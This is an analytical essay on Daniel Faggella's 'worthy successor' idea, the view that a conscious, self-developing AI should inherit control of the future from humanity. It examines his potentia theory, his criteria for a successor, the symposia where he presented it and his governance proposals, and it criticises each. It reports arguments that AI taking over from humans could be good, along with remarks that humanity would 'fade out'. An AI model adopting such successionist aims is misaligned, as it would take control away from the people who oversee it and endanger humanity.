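# Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor: The Case for Building an AI to Inherit the Future

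## What a worthy successor is and how Faggella came to the idea

"Worthy successor" is Daniel Faggella's term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Faggella runs a market research firm that studies how companies use AI, and he hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what might come after people. He thinks creating such a being is the proper aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects a posthuman transition, in which control of the world passes from present-day humans to other or greatly altered minds, and he wants people to argue now about what would make that transition good.

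### Two wordings of the definition

Faggella has described a worthy successor in more than one way. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, written for the trade publisher TechTarget, reports his description of an entity that would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The article is undated, though its discussion of election deepfakes would fit 2024. The opening of a June 2025 WIRED report, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives the "moral aim" of advanced AI as creating a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide where life goes from here. The phrase was in use by 3 May 2024, the date of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), which spends about fifteen minutes on what a worthy successor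 is.

The two wordings set different tests. TechTarget's compares the moral value of the entity with that of humanity, regardless of anyone's opinion. Under WIRED's, the test is what a person would prefer. A machine could pass one and fail the other. It might have more moral value than all of humanity, yet almost everyone who understood it might not want it in control. A machine with no inner life might also win the whole world's affection. The definition makes most sense if a successor has to pass both tests.

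Faggella compares a successor's capability with that of all humanity taken together, which is a much higher bar than AGI. The difference matters because some people think AGI is already here. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers only intellectual work at a computer. Two months earlier, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Even if Huang and Brockman were right, a system that matches human experts at computer work would not be better able to survive than our species is, and we could conclude nothing about its moral value.

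The word "(subsequently)" in the TechTarget wording implies that the entity's moral worth follows from its powers. Many people would deny that. A search engine can retrieve more than any librarian, but nobody concludes that it matters more than the librarian. Faggella's reply rests on a theory of value built around what he calls potentia, and much of his case for a successor depends on that theory. WIRED's wording leaves out the inference from power to moral worth and mentions wisdom instead, though "powerful and wise" is the reporter's phrase, not Faggella's.

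The word "gladly" also narrows the definition. A captain with a dying crew may hand the wheel to a stranger to avoid the rocks, but not gladly, and a successor that people accepted on those terms would not qualify. The definition does not settle whose gladness counts. It addresses a single reader, "you", and gives no rule for the case where you are delighted and your neighbour is horrified. Faggella partly concedes this in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with the technology journalist John Koetsier, where he grants that different people define a worthy successor differently.

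Humans would also give up control, meaning the authority to decide where life goes. This transfer can be called the handoff. It could in principle leave people alive and comfortable, but Faggella doubts that this would last long. He told TechTarget's podcast that soon after AGI "humanity would be attenuated", that "we would fade out", and that the larger question is whether we do so in a friendly way or a bad one.

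### Emerj and The Trajectory

Faggella is the founder and chief executive of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which tracks where banks, drug developers and retailers get value from AI. He came to AI research through positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, and discussed that path with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (2026). According to Koetsier, Faggella has interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders.

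Those interviews seem to have shaped his sense that almost nobody wants to discuss the subject. He told Koetsier that most of the executives he meets assume that in twenty years their children will take the grandchildren to the family lake house, perhaps with a better phone and a self-driving car. Some experts have changed their minds about the risks of AI. When Faggella polled thirty or forty PhDs about eight or nine years before that conversation, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio answered that the risk was not worth considering even over a century. Bengio now takes it very seriously. According to Faggella, Bengio says he dismissed the risk because the systems had looked too stupid to worry about and because it was painful to think that his life's work might help to end humanity.

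Faggella pursues the question outside his day job on his podcast, The Trajectory. Its standing agenda, set out in *Martin Rees*, the notes to an episode with the British cosmologist, covers who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what posthuman future we are or should be moving towards, and what to do about it. One series, called Worthy Successor, asks guests which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. Faggella billed its sixth episode, *Joscha Bach*, as the "final installment", but the series continued. The twenty-third, *Francis Heylighen* (2026), came out in February, and Castfox's page *The Trajectory* lists a thirtieth on 22 May. The audience is small by podcast standards, between 3,800 and 17,000 listeners an episode on Castfox's estimate, but the guests have included Bengio and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

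### Four hypotheses and two questions

Faggella's reasoning is easiest to see in *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an undated Emerj essay that never uses the phrase "worthy successor". Its vocabulary suggests that he wrote it before he had settled on the term. The essay starts from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of agreed priorities such as ending hunger and poverty. Faggella supports the goals but thinks they are popular because they are limited to reducing suffering, which nearly everyone favors, and leave open what reducing it is ultimately for. He asks whether, a hundred years on, a planet of slightly happier humans and animals is really the highest thing we can imagine.

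He then lays down four hypotheses:

1. Within twenty to forty years, much of humanity will have enhanced its own cognition.
2. Humanity is reasonably likely to develop superintelligent AI during the twenty-first century.
3. Humanity, like every species before it, will either go extinct or turn into something beyond itself, because no species can stay unchanged forever.
4. Humanity is amoral, and has an incentive to fight whenever fighting serves its aims.

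Given these, he says, the only two major questions left are what a beneficial transition beyond humanity would be and how we get there without destroying ourselves.

Faggella's claim that humanity will either go extinct or transform rules out staying as we are. His forecasts about enhancement and superintelligence place that outcome within the lifetime of people now living. His bleak view of human nature explains why he asks a second question, since he thinks rival nations with different visions of the future would slide into an arms race. To prevent this, he proposes shared global goals and some means of monitoring and steering research. That would require a species he considers amoral to agree on a moral goal, a difficulty he half admits when he calls the hope "unreasonably optimistic".

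The essay also sketches several futures that people might aim for. In one, people live mostly in virtual reality with computers wired to their brains. In another, AI runs the economy while people make art and look after one another. In a third, nations ban brain augmentation and hold AI back so that present-day humans remain dominant for as long as possible. In a fourth, a superintelligent and conscious AI, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, spreads through the galaxy in a state of almost unlimited bliss. Faggella says this last future "may be among the best utilitarian outcomes", judged by total well-being. His later idea of a worthy successor is already recognisable in it, but here he presents it as one option among several and warns that all of them could turn dystopian.

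### Does it follow that we should choose what comes next?

The claim that humanity will not last unchanged is hard to dispute, and even Faggella's critics tend to grant it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), an essay hostile to the whole movement, concedes that nobody can expect human beings to look the same in a thousand or a million years. But the claim establishes little on its own.

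The claim that humanity won't last in its present form is about very long timescales. A woman who knows she will die has a reason to write a will, but not yet a reason to move out of her house. If humanity has a hundred thousand years left in something like its present form, choosing a successor this century would be strangely hasty, so the urgency has to come entirely from the forecasts about enhancement and superintelligence. Those are ordinary empirical predictions that may well be right, but the fate of past species is not evidence for them.

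"Turning into something beyond itself" also covers two different processes. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post written from within the AI safety community, distinguishes them by comparing our descent from apes with a hypothetical in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilized the chimps and took over the planet. Both end with a better mind in charge, but only in the first are the new rulers descended from the old. Someone who cares about that difference can accept everything Faggella says about the impermanence of species and still want our actual descendants to inherit, even if that future is slower and contains less total value. The same post allows that a worthy AI successor would be worth attempting if human extinction were close to inevitable. It rejects choosing one because it would be *better* than us, which is what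 "gladly prefer" requires.

Faggella's own comments raise another difficulty. Choosing a successor requires control, but he told TechTarget that he does not think "we'll have much control" over how humanity fades. Advice about choosing is pointless if people have no control, and if they have a lot, they could use it to delay a successor or forbid one altogether. The argument therefore requires that people have enough influence to affect which minds come next but too little to stop any from coming. That may be our situation, but it is a narrow range, and the four hypotheses do not show that we are in it.

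The conditional part of the argument survives. If other minds are likely to take over soon, and what people do now affects which ones, then it would be reckless not to ask which would be good. This seems right, and it is enough to justify Faggella's two questions. But he needs the theory of value to show that any successor would be preferable to us.

### Tools, accidents and upgrades

People mistake several other ideas for a worthy successor, and Faggella distinguishes them with a grid of nine boxes, which he explained to Koetsier. The columns show the future a person hopes for. People in the "preservation" column want hard rules against anything that goes even slightly beyond humanity. Those in "progression" welcome brain augmentation and strong AI, as long as human identity and values stay at the core. Those in "ascension" hope intelligence will rise as far above us as we have risen above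 amino acids. The rows show how to get there, whether by tight control, international collaboration, or no regulation. Faggella places himself in ascension through collaboration, and adds that it may make sense to spend a while in progression first.

AI as a tool belongs in the progression column because people set its goals, however powerful it is. Faggella earns his living from tools of this kind and doesn't object to them as such. His invitation to the WIRED reporter said that the gathering was "Not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", and "eternally" suggests that his objection is to AI remaining a tool forever.

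Faggella does not count every AI that might replace us as a worthy successor. Successionism, the view that it could be good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life, has stricter and looser forms. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, in which the Google co-founder Larry Page holds a loose form. He would stop restraining digital minds and "let the best minds win", which makes whatever wins the best by definition. The AI researcher Richard Sutton is more careful in the same essay, saying that our disappearance would be acceptable *if* we were really holding the universe back. Faggella is stricter than Page. He told Koetsier that he does not believe "a worthy successor will come automatically", and that running the first thing that "smells like strong AI" on an enormous number of chips might produce nothing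 of value. On this view, an AI could wipe us out, rule the galaxy and still be a catastrophe, because nothing worthwhile replaced what it destroyed. Wright devoted a chapter of the January 2026 conversation to whether Faggella is a successionist. By the broad definition he surely is, but he requires the successor to be worthy, and many systems would not meet that condition.

Human enhancement is the idea closest to the worthy successor. Vox distinguishes transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going on better hardware, from posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Faggella finds the transhumanist hope lovely but does not believe it. He told Koetsier that brain implants might help to bring AGI about, but that once it exists he sees little an upgraded human could add. The most he hopes for is that the AGI, as an act of charity, might upload human minds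 into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. They could live through a trillion years of bliss there, in what might be six hours of Earth time, until it found a more productive use for the cube. Even then, the successor would be the AGI, not the uploaded humans.

### San Francisco and New York

Beyond the podcast, Faggella has presented the idea in person to people who build AI. The symposium that WIRED reported on in June 2025 brought about 100 guests, including AI researchers and philosophers, to a $30 million mansion above the Golden Gate Bridge to discuss the posthuman transition.

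A second, invitation-only symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter, who was allowed to attend on the condition of naming only the keynote speakers, saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy in the audience. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella said this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. In his own talk, Faggella asked the audience not to tie its moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes", and he received loud applause.

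The evidence for Vox's conclusion that successionism is "becoming highly influential" is weaker than the guest list suggests. People attend such events out of curiosity, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who dislikes the idea and hears it often, told the Wall Street Journal that its believers are few, though well placed. The guests in New York also wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging with AI. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Faggella could hardly accept that as a standard, since almost any chatbot would meet it.

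## Potentia, consciousness and autopoiesis: what makes a successor worthy

The researcher in New York was content with AIs that had learned from human writing. Faggella asks for a good deal more, because he has a theory of what makes anything valuable, and that theory starts with living things in general and not with people. His talks, interviews and essays together give roughly this argument:

1. Living things strive to persist.
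2. They persist by using powers, such as a bacterium's ability to swim towards sugar or a person's ability to store food for the winter. Faggella's word for these powers is potentia.
3. Over the course of evolution these powers have multiplied, and new powers have brought new kinds of experience and new things worth having.
4. Humans can reach only a small part of what is possible, so most possible value lies beyond them.
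5. The highest aim is therefore to keep the expansion going, whichever beings carry it on.

According to WIRED's report on the San Francisco symposium, Faggella calls this outlook axiological cosmism (axiology is the study of value). On this view, intelligence exists to expand what is possible and valuable, not only to serve human needs.

The most attractive part of Faggella's argument is the idea that new powers bring new kinds of value. A sponge has no neurons and presumably can't feel fear. A dog can feel fear and miss its owner, but it can't regret a wasted decade or follow a fugue. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, a guest on Faggella's podcast, studies such jumps as "meta-system transitions", in which new levels of organization "create entirely new categories of existence", according to the episode's notes.

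Faggella thinks that we are now in the dog's position. In his Emerj essay he compares the leap from humans to superintelligence with the leap from bacteria to humans. It would indeed be odd if no new kinds of good could appear after our species. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a simpler way for a being to matter more than we do, by having much more of something we already care about, such as the capacity for pleasure. Faggella's claim is bolder, since he expects goods that we don't yet have names for. But the history of life supports only the conclusion that such goods probably exist. It is a guess that they make up *most* of what is valuable, and also a guess that an AI would find them.

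The conclusion also shifts value from the human species to the process of life. In *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, the notes to a 2026 episode, Faggella asks how to ensure a good trajectory once AGI and human-machine merger expand "the process of life beyond humanity". His notes to *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity* introduce the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, who thinks humanity is one expression of a much larger creative process and not the center of value. Anyone who accepts this view will see people as the present carriers of a process that could continue without them.

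### What Faggella takes from Spinoza

Faggella borrowed the word potentia from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, who used two Latin words for power. *Power*, a scholarly entry on Spinoza's thought, explains potentia as causal efficacy, or a thing's power of acting, while potestas usually concerns politics. Faggella uses both words in the title of an essay on governing AGI, *Potentia and Potestas*.

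Potentia rests on Spinoza's doctrine of conatus, or striving, which holds that each thing, insofar as it is in itself, "endeavours to persevere in its being" (in the translation on the legal theory site Critical Legal Thinking). The term was also long used in physics. Garau's reference entry, *Conatus*, connects it with inertia, projectiles and early modern mechanics, and Critical Legal Thinking traces Spinoza's version partly to Descartes's idea that striving is a kind of inertia. Conatus therefore doesn't require desire, and a stone has it as much as a stag does.

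Spinoza identified a thing's striving with its power to act, and in the *Ethics* he wrote that by virtue and power he meant the same thing. This partly explains the inference from power to moral worth in the definition that Sutner reported.

Faggella keeps Spinoza's idea of striving, the powers that serve it and the close tie between power and worth, but he changes much else. He treats potentia as a stock that evolution has built up and that AI could enlarge. For Spinoza, particular things gain and lose power, but the total in nature cannot grow. He derived all things from a single, infinite, self-caused substance, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Power (potentia)* (2013) explains. Spinoza also denied that nature has any goal, and thought that people who find purposes in it are projecting their own.

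In the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that a thing becomes more perfect when its power of acting grows *as the kind of thing it is*, and that turning into a man would destroy a horse as surely as turning into an insect. This is especially awkward for a theory of succession, because it implies that a superintelligence that replaced humanity would end us rather than increase our power, even though it had powers of its own. Faggella can still borrow a word from Spinoza and improve on it, but he can't rely on Spinoza's authority for his most important step, from "each thing strives to keep going" to "the whole should keep expanding".

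### Two traits, or three?

WIRED reported that Faggella, in his San Francisco talk, named two traits that a worthy successor must have: consciousness and autopoiesis. His conversation with Wright also includes a chapter on "Two traits of a worthy successor". Faggella's idea of autopoiesis includes open-ended expansion, which might otherwise look like a third requirement.

Faggella requires consciousness because he values powers for the experiences and goods they make possible, and an AI that feels nothing would gain none of these for itself. It could still be useful to others, as a dam or a vaccine is, but if no one else were left, its achievements would benefit no one. This is why Faggella warned Koetsier that the first strong AI might produce nothing of value.

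Faggella uses the word "autopoiesis" differently from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined it in the early 1970s to describe how a living cell continually produces itself. The cell's chemical reactions make the membrane and enzymes that keep those same reactions going, and the cell keeps its organization as its parts are replaced. A cell that never divides is still autopoietic, even though natural selection cannot act without reproduction. In *Evolution as Cosmic Cognition* (2024), a dialogue with the evolutionary theorist Richard Watson, one speaker reports the autopoietic theorists' view that self-production logically comes before reproduction, so evolution presupposes self-production.

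Faggella uses autopoiesis to mean the capacity to evolve and to generate new powers and experiences, as well as self-maintenance. This nearly reverses Maturana and Varela's idea, since their cell succeeds by remaining what it is, while his successor has to become something else. He is entitled to the wider meaning, but it hides that he is asking for two abilities, and a successor could have one without the other. A successor that could not maintain itself would last only as long as someone else kept its power stations running. One that maintained itself perfectly but never developed would fix the amount and variety of value in the universe at their starting level, which on Faggella's theory would be an enormous waste.

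Scholars disagree about whether any computer program could have this trait. Jaeger (2023), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they produce themselves, whereas an algorithm's environment and target are provided by something outside it. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon made a similar argument as Faggella's guest. According to the episode notes, he called language models a "deep fake" of intelligence, able to imitate speech without wanting anything or caring what is true. If Jaeger is right, a program would still be pursuing goals set by something else, however long it spent rewriting itself.

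This argument is stronger against present software than against machines in general. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, rejects Faggella's conclusion but sees nothing to stop machines from designing, building and maintaining one another. Such a system would come much closer to manufacturing itself than any chatbot does.

A machine with autopoiesis and little else might also be very dangerous. *Modelling the Threat from AI* warns that machines that seek energy and reproduce themselves could become invasive and unpredictable well below superintelligence, since bacteria, slime molds and insects had robust agency long before cognition evolved. The order in which the traits arrive therefore matters a good deal. Requiring a successor to have both autopoiesis and consciousness does not prevent a system from acquiring the first early and the second never.

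### An illustration: three machines

Imagine three AIs, all far more intelligent than humanity and all able to keep themselves running without help.

The Builder has no conscious experience. It repairs and redesigns itself, settles other star systems and solves problems that no human could state, and its powers grow without limit. It fails Faggella's standard because nobody is there to enjoy or value what it does, though on a crude reading of potentia it would be an excellent successor. Strictly, it also has only half of autopoiesis, because it generates new powers but no new experiences.

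The Lotus feels boundless joy and never learns, changes or wants anything else. It replaces each worn part with an identical one. Its failure to change is no defect under Maturana and Varela's concept of autopoiesis, but Faggella would consider it one. A classical utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total happiness, might prefer the Lotus to every alternative.

The Explorer is the kind of mind Faggella hopes for, both conscious and still developing. It acquires new senses, then new arts and emotions that depend on those senses.

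But the Explorer would still be conscious and expanding if some of its new emotions were forms of agony, or if it kept inventing new ways to be cruel to lesser minds. The two traits are therefore at most necessary conditions for worthiness, and something else has to rule out such an Explorer. WIRED's wording of the definition, under which people would "gladly prefer" the successor, might do so, but it describes people's preferences rather than a trait of the machine.

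The Lotus raises the question of whether Faggella's own view changed. In the Emerj essay he counted a blissful superintelligence as possibly one of the "best utilitarian outcomes", and pointed readers to the "utilitronium shockwave", a thought experiment in which all matter is turned into whatever yields the most well-being. But the AI in that essay also converts planets into computing hardware "to expand its intelligence and understanding", so it is growing as well as blissful, and he may have used the word "utilitarian" to report how one school would judge the outcome. It is therefore unclear whether he ever endorsed the Lotus. Still, bliss is what makes that future good in the essay, whereas in the later theory it is mainly expansion.

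His reason for the shift is unclear. It is probably the one in the Emerj essay, where he says that change is constant and that there is "no ultimate or singular destination". A permanent state of bliss would be such a destination. His remark to Koetsier about uploaded humans suggests the same reason, since he imagined the AGI ending their bliss once it found a more productive use for the hardware. He doesn't argue in either place that growth is better than happiness, and a convinced utilitarian could fairly ask him to.

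### From growth to goodness, and from goodness to control

Philosophers since David Hume have objected to arguments that infer how things ought to be from how they are. Minazzi (2025), in *On the Wertfreiheit of science*, describes the fault as a surreptitious conversion of "is" into "ought". Faggella's five steps look vulnerable to this objection, because the fact that powers have multiplied in the past doesn't imply that anyone ought to go on multiplying them.

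He can avoid the fallacy by adding a premise about value, for instance that new kinds of conscious experience are good. This is probably the fairest way to read him, but the argument then depends entirely on that premise, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Evolution gave us music, but also chronic pain and the dread of death. It has also taken powers away. Tapeworms, for example, have no guts, though their ancestors did. We are also rather poor judges of whether the whole sequence has been good, because we are its latest product.

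Faggella comes closest to a reply when he says that a worthy successor won't come automatically. He doesn't think every increase in power is an improvement, and his consciousness requirement excludes powers that nobody feels. But that requirement doesn't help distinguish good experiences from bad ones.

Asking people to judge goods that lie beyond their reach raises a further difficulty. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is a better state than ours, and he questions the argument that it is. Faggella needs a similar comparison. But if most of a successor's goods are beyond human understanding, we can't inspect them and conclude that they are better. We would have to take them on trust, and to "gladly prefer" something on trust is different from preferring it for merits we can see.

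Even a being with more value than all of us would not obviously have a right to rule. Shapiro, who reads potentia as something like "the spark of life", asks by what moral framework we ought to step aside, and calls the move from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur. He has a point, since a patient in intensive care has a stronger claim on a hospital's resources than the visitors do, but no resulting right to run the hospital. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources. Such minds could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view and still leave humans worse off, because they would have stronger claims to scarce resources. That argument is about how to divide resources, but Faggella needs one about who should have authority, and the best one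 open to him is that only a mind that can perceive the new goods could steer towards them.

### A quantity without a unit

To say that potentia has grown, or that one successor would have more of it than another, we need a way to compare different powers, and none exists. Microbes have survived for more than three billion years and our species for about three hundred thousand, so we rank well below them if we measure by survival and above them if we measure by mathematical ability. There is also no common scale for comparing an octopus's ability to taste with its arms, or a bat's ability to hunt by echo, with a human's ability to write.

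Researchers have not agreed on what counts as human-level machine intelligence, or AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Potentia is a much broader concept than AGI, so we should expect worse disagreements about it.

One of Faggella's guests, the philosopher David Pearce, does propose a common scale. *A Negative Utilitarian Vision for AGI* (Faggella, 2026) summarizes his view that the pleasure-pain axis reveals the world's built-in metric of disvalue, and that our overriding duty is to phase out suffering throughout the living world. Pearce would replace suffering with "gradients of bliss" that remain sensitive to information, so his ideal creature, unlike the Lotus, could still respond and learn. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure in practice, but they at least give us one thing to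 look for.

In the Emerj essay, Faggella suggested a way to do without a measure. Humanity can't aim at an exact endpoint, he wrote, but it might more or less agree on "constellations" of futures that are probably beneficial or probably detrimental, and correct its course as it learns. That seems reasonable for the extremes, since nearly everyone would rank a galaxy of flourishing minds above a galaxy of paperclips. It helps much less with the decisions people would actually face, such as whether to hand over control now or wait fifty years for a better candidate.

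### When the traits conflict

Consciousness and autopoiesis can also conflict. Suppose the Explorer discovers that its feelings use energy and add nothing to its performance. A system free to change anything about itself could remove them, and after enough rounds of improvement the Explorer would be a Builder. Its kindness, if it had any, could disappear the same way.

The obvious remedy is to forbid the successor to alter its own consciousness. But then its expansion is no longer fully open-ended, and its limited human makers have decided in advance which part of it is too precious to change. Faggella could accept that, but he would then be ranking consciousness above growth and conceding that some things are worth preserving as they are, which is what people in the "preservation" column of his grid say about humanity.

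A milder form of the problem came up when Faggella interviewed Emmett Shear, chief executive of the AI company SoftMax and, briefly, of OpenAI. They discussed what The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life* (2025) calls the "uncomfortable trade-offs between safety and stagnation". The more tightly we constrain a mind to keep it safe, the closer it comes to the Lotus, but a mind with no constraints might turn into anything.

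### No accepted test for consciousness

The gravest practical objection is that nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Scientists have not even settled how consciousness arises in people. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories work together, published a test of two leading theories in *Nature*, using recordings of brain activity from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both. Bennett (2025) begins *How to Build Conscious Machines*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, by asking what consciousness is. In 2026 the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin suggested on Faggella's podcast that increasingly autonomous AI may force us to rethink basic assumptions about consciousness and agency (The Trajectory, *The Life Force Beyond Biology*).

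We credit dogs with feelings, even without a theory of consciousness, because their brains and behavior resemble ours and we share ancestors with them. An AI offers weaker evidence. If it has learned from human writing, it could produce descriptions of joy and pain whether or not it felt anything. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* makes the same point about posthumans in general, arguing that if one bore little resemblance to us, we could not get a trustworthy answer by asking it or know which signals in its machinery to look for. Checking that it gets what it is built to seek would not help either, since by that standard a machine built only to make paperclips would be happy whenever it made one.

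Faggella's warning to Koetsier suggests that he accepts the danger. That danger is a strong reason to delay, because without a test nobody could know whether a candidate had met his first requirement. The mistake wouldn't show up afterwards either, since a successor that felt nothing could survive, spread and develop just as a worthy one would, and could tell the last humans it was glad to be alive if they asked.

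## What Faggella asks of AI developers and governments

The risk of a mistake that nobody could detect afterwards is a reason to go slowly. Faggella told Koetsier that he is "not trying to rush" and that a lot more work has to come first. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, also welcomes minds beyond ours. But according to Vox, he has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and wants people to help it by developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

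The two men differ over what a race would produce. A race rewards abilities that a laboratory can measure and sell, and it can do neither with consciousness. A company six weeks behind its rival is unlikely to spend a year finding out whether its model feels anything. But the ability to keep running without help would be worth paying for. So a race could quite easily produce the unfeeling Builder.

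In *The International Governance of AI*, an undated essay subtitled "We Unite or We Fight", Faggella admits that ungoverned conflict might create a far more capable AI, better able to survive and to populate the galaxy. If he valued power alone, this would be an argument for racing, but he can resist it because he also requires consciousness. He adds that nobody can tell which paths would lead to more suffering or less.

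### The race and the silence about it

Faggella regards an arms race as normal for any powerful new technology. He treats Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI as the start of an open contest over who should build superintelligence. He expects the United States and China to lead it, a few other countries to contribute inventions, and most weaker countries to try to regulate. He thinks the contestants will seek "unassailable relative power" while trying to look benevolent.

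Faggella thinks the same incentives keep the laboratories quiet. In a remark to WIRED, which Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* repeats, he said the big labs know that AGI will probably end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". This is too strong, because leaders of the largest labs have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Their silence is more plausibly about what they would want to come after people, since a chief executive who named a preferred successor to the human race would face awkward questions from customers and regulators.

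Faggella mostly asks developers for candor. In Emerj's *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, he complains that people argue about whether to speed AI up and how to make it safe, which he calls "minor disagreements" beside the question of what AI is ultimately for. He also wants less moralizing from founders who call every regulation anti-capitalist and from policymakers who drone on about the evils of technology, and he wants each side to admit what it stands to gain. These requests are reasonable, but on his own account speed is not a minor disagreement. If a race tends to produce the wrong kind of mind, the pace of development partly determines what AI turns out to be for.

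### Two goals for governments

Faggella's proposals for governments are more detailed. Sutner and Ajao report his general view that there should be the right amount of AI regulation, but the Emerj essay on long-term global goals proposes two specific goals. The "North Star" goal is for humanity to agree roughly which kinds of future intelligence to move towards and which to avoid. The other is global transparency and steering, so that governments can see what researchers are doing and guide it.

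The process would have four stages. Nations would first agree on a set of good and bad scenarios. A council of nations would then decide which kinds of AI and brain enhancement to explore and which to leave alone for now. Inspectors would watch for forbidden work. Governments would revise the scenarios as they learned more, and redirect research to match. Faggella uses the United Nations as a familiar example but does not insist that it run the process. He also expects countries to save effort, because they would not need to repeat each other's experiments and would learn about new risks together.

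Inspection is the hard part. Faggella concedes that nobody could trace and understand the code on every computer on the internet, let alone on offline machines. Inspectors would therefore have to watch proxies, observable signs that usually accompany dangerous research. He does not name any, but obvious candidates today are large purchases of advanced chips and the electricity that big data centers use.

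Such proxies are useful but become less reliable over time. A laboratory that knew the threshold could stay under it by spreading its work over many small sites, and a better algorithm could get the same result from fewer chips. The proxies also track only how powerful a system might be, not whether it is conscious, so inspectors could use them to enforce a pause but not to tell a worthy candidate from an unconscious one.

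Faggella also forecasts how countries would bargain. He divides countries and companies into the "Tech Powerful", who are likely to develop and profit from strong AI, and the "Less Powerful", who are not. He expects the powerful to oppose international governance, favor fast development, and keep the most advanced projects at home, citing effectiveness. The less powerful would support governance, prefer a slower pace, and ask for a share of the research, citing fairness. If a governing body did form, the powerful would want permanent seats on it, like those in the UN Security Council. Some large companies would see that regulation was coming anyway and embrace it early to help their image.

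Most of this is believable. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, likewise argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, because it hosts so many of the largest firms. That overstates the case, since a disaster in an American laboratory would hurt Americans as much as anyone. But the demand for permanent seats is a serious problem for Faggella's plan, because the countries most in need of inspection would be best placed to block it.

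### "We Unite or We Fight"

The governance essay covers similar ground but starts from gloomier premises. In it, Faggella assumes that people always act in their own interest (psychological egoism) and that a war in the age of AGI could end in human extinction. He compares technology to a sped-up form of evolution that people may be able to slow and guide but not stop.

He then plans backwards from the far future. Humanity would first choose its ultimate goals and values, then the scenarios it prefers for the next 100 to 200 years, then those for the next 20 to 60. Finally, it would set present policies and assign roles to nations and organizations. A global body would maintain a "living map" of these scenarios and a set of rules for developing intelligence lawfully, with a task force to detect stockpiling and reckless projects. To build trust in the meantime, he recommends instant machine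 translation, student exchanges, freer communication between Americans and Chinese, and more democracies, though he admits the last may reflect his own "Western bias".

This order puts the hardest agreement first, since two governments can agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch codes without agreeing on what the world should be like in 2200. The plan also needs time. When Faggella wrote the essay, he expected super-powerful AI between 2040 and 2060, but he later told Koetsier that we may have only two or three years to find out what happens. It would be hard to hold a worldwide debate about ultimate values in that time. He still pointed listeners to the essay in late 2024, in the notes to The Trajectory's *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination* (2024), an interview with Stephen Ibaraki, who founded the UN's AI for Good initiative.

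Faggella writes in the essay that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", that agreement on regulation probably is too, and that united governance may be impossible without a war. The best he can suggest is an international order that assumes selfishness and guards against it. Perfectly selfish people might sign a treaty to avoid being killed, but they would never *gladly* give up the future to another being because of its moral worth. If Faggella is right about human nature, then nobody, including him, could want to hand over the future for that reason, which is a deeper problem for him than the difficulty of reaching agreement.

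### The matrix of positions

Faggella's grid of views on AGI is an attempt to start such a conversation. He describes it to Koetsier as a "tool for discourse" and warns against treating a box as a permanent identity. Numbers mark the future a person hopes for, and letters mark the route to it. Each cell below explains what that combination implies and lists the people Faggella placed there.

| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
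|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Control** | Strict bans on anything beyond humanity | Strong AI as a tool under strict control (Roman Yampolskiy, on the border with A1) | A tightly controlled program to create posthuman minds |
| **B. Collaboration** | Treaties against anything beyond humanity | Treaties that allow AI and augmentation but keep people at the core (Yoshua Bengio) | Treaties that guide a move to posthuman minds (Faggella) |
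| **C. Openness** | No rules, and a hope that nobody goes too far | Unregulated tools and augmentation | Unregulated development of posthuman minds |

Cell C1 is close to a contradiction. Faggella observes that people who want preservation drift towards control because little else could stop AI and brain implants. He says the risk of control is authoritarianism.

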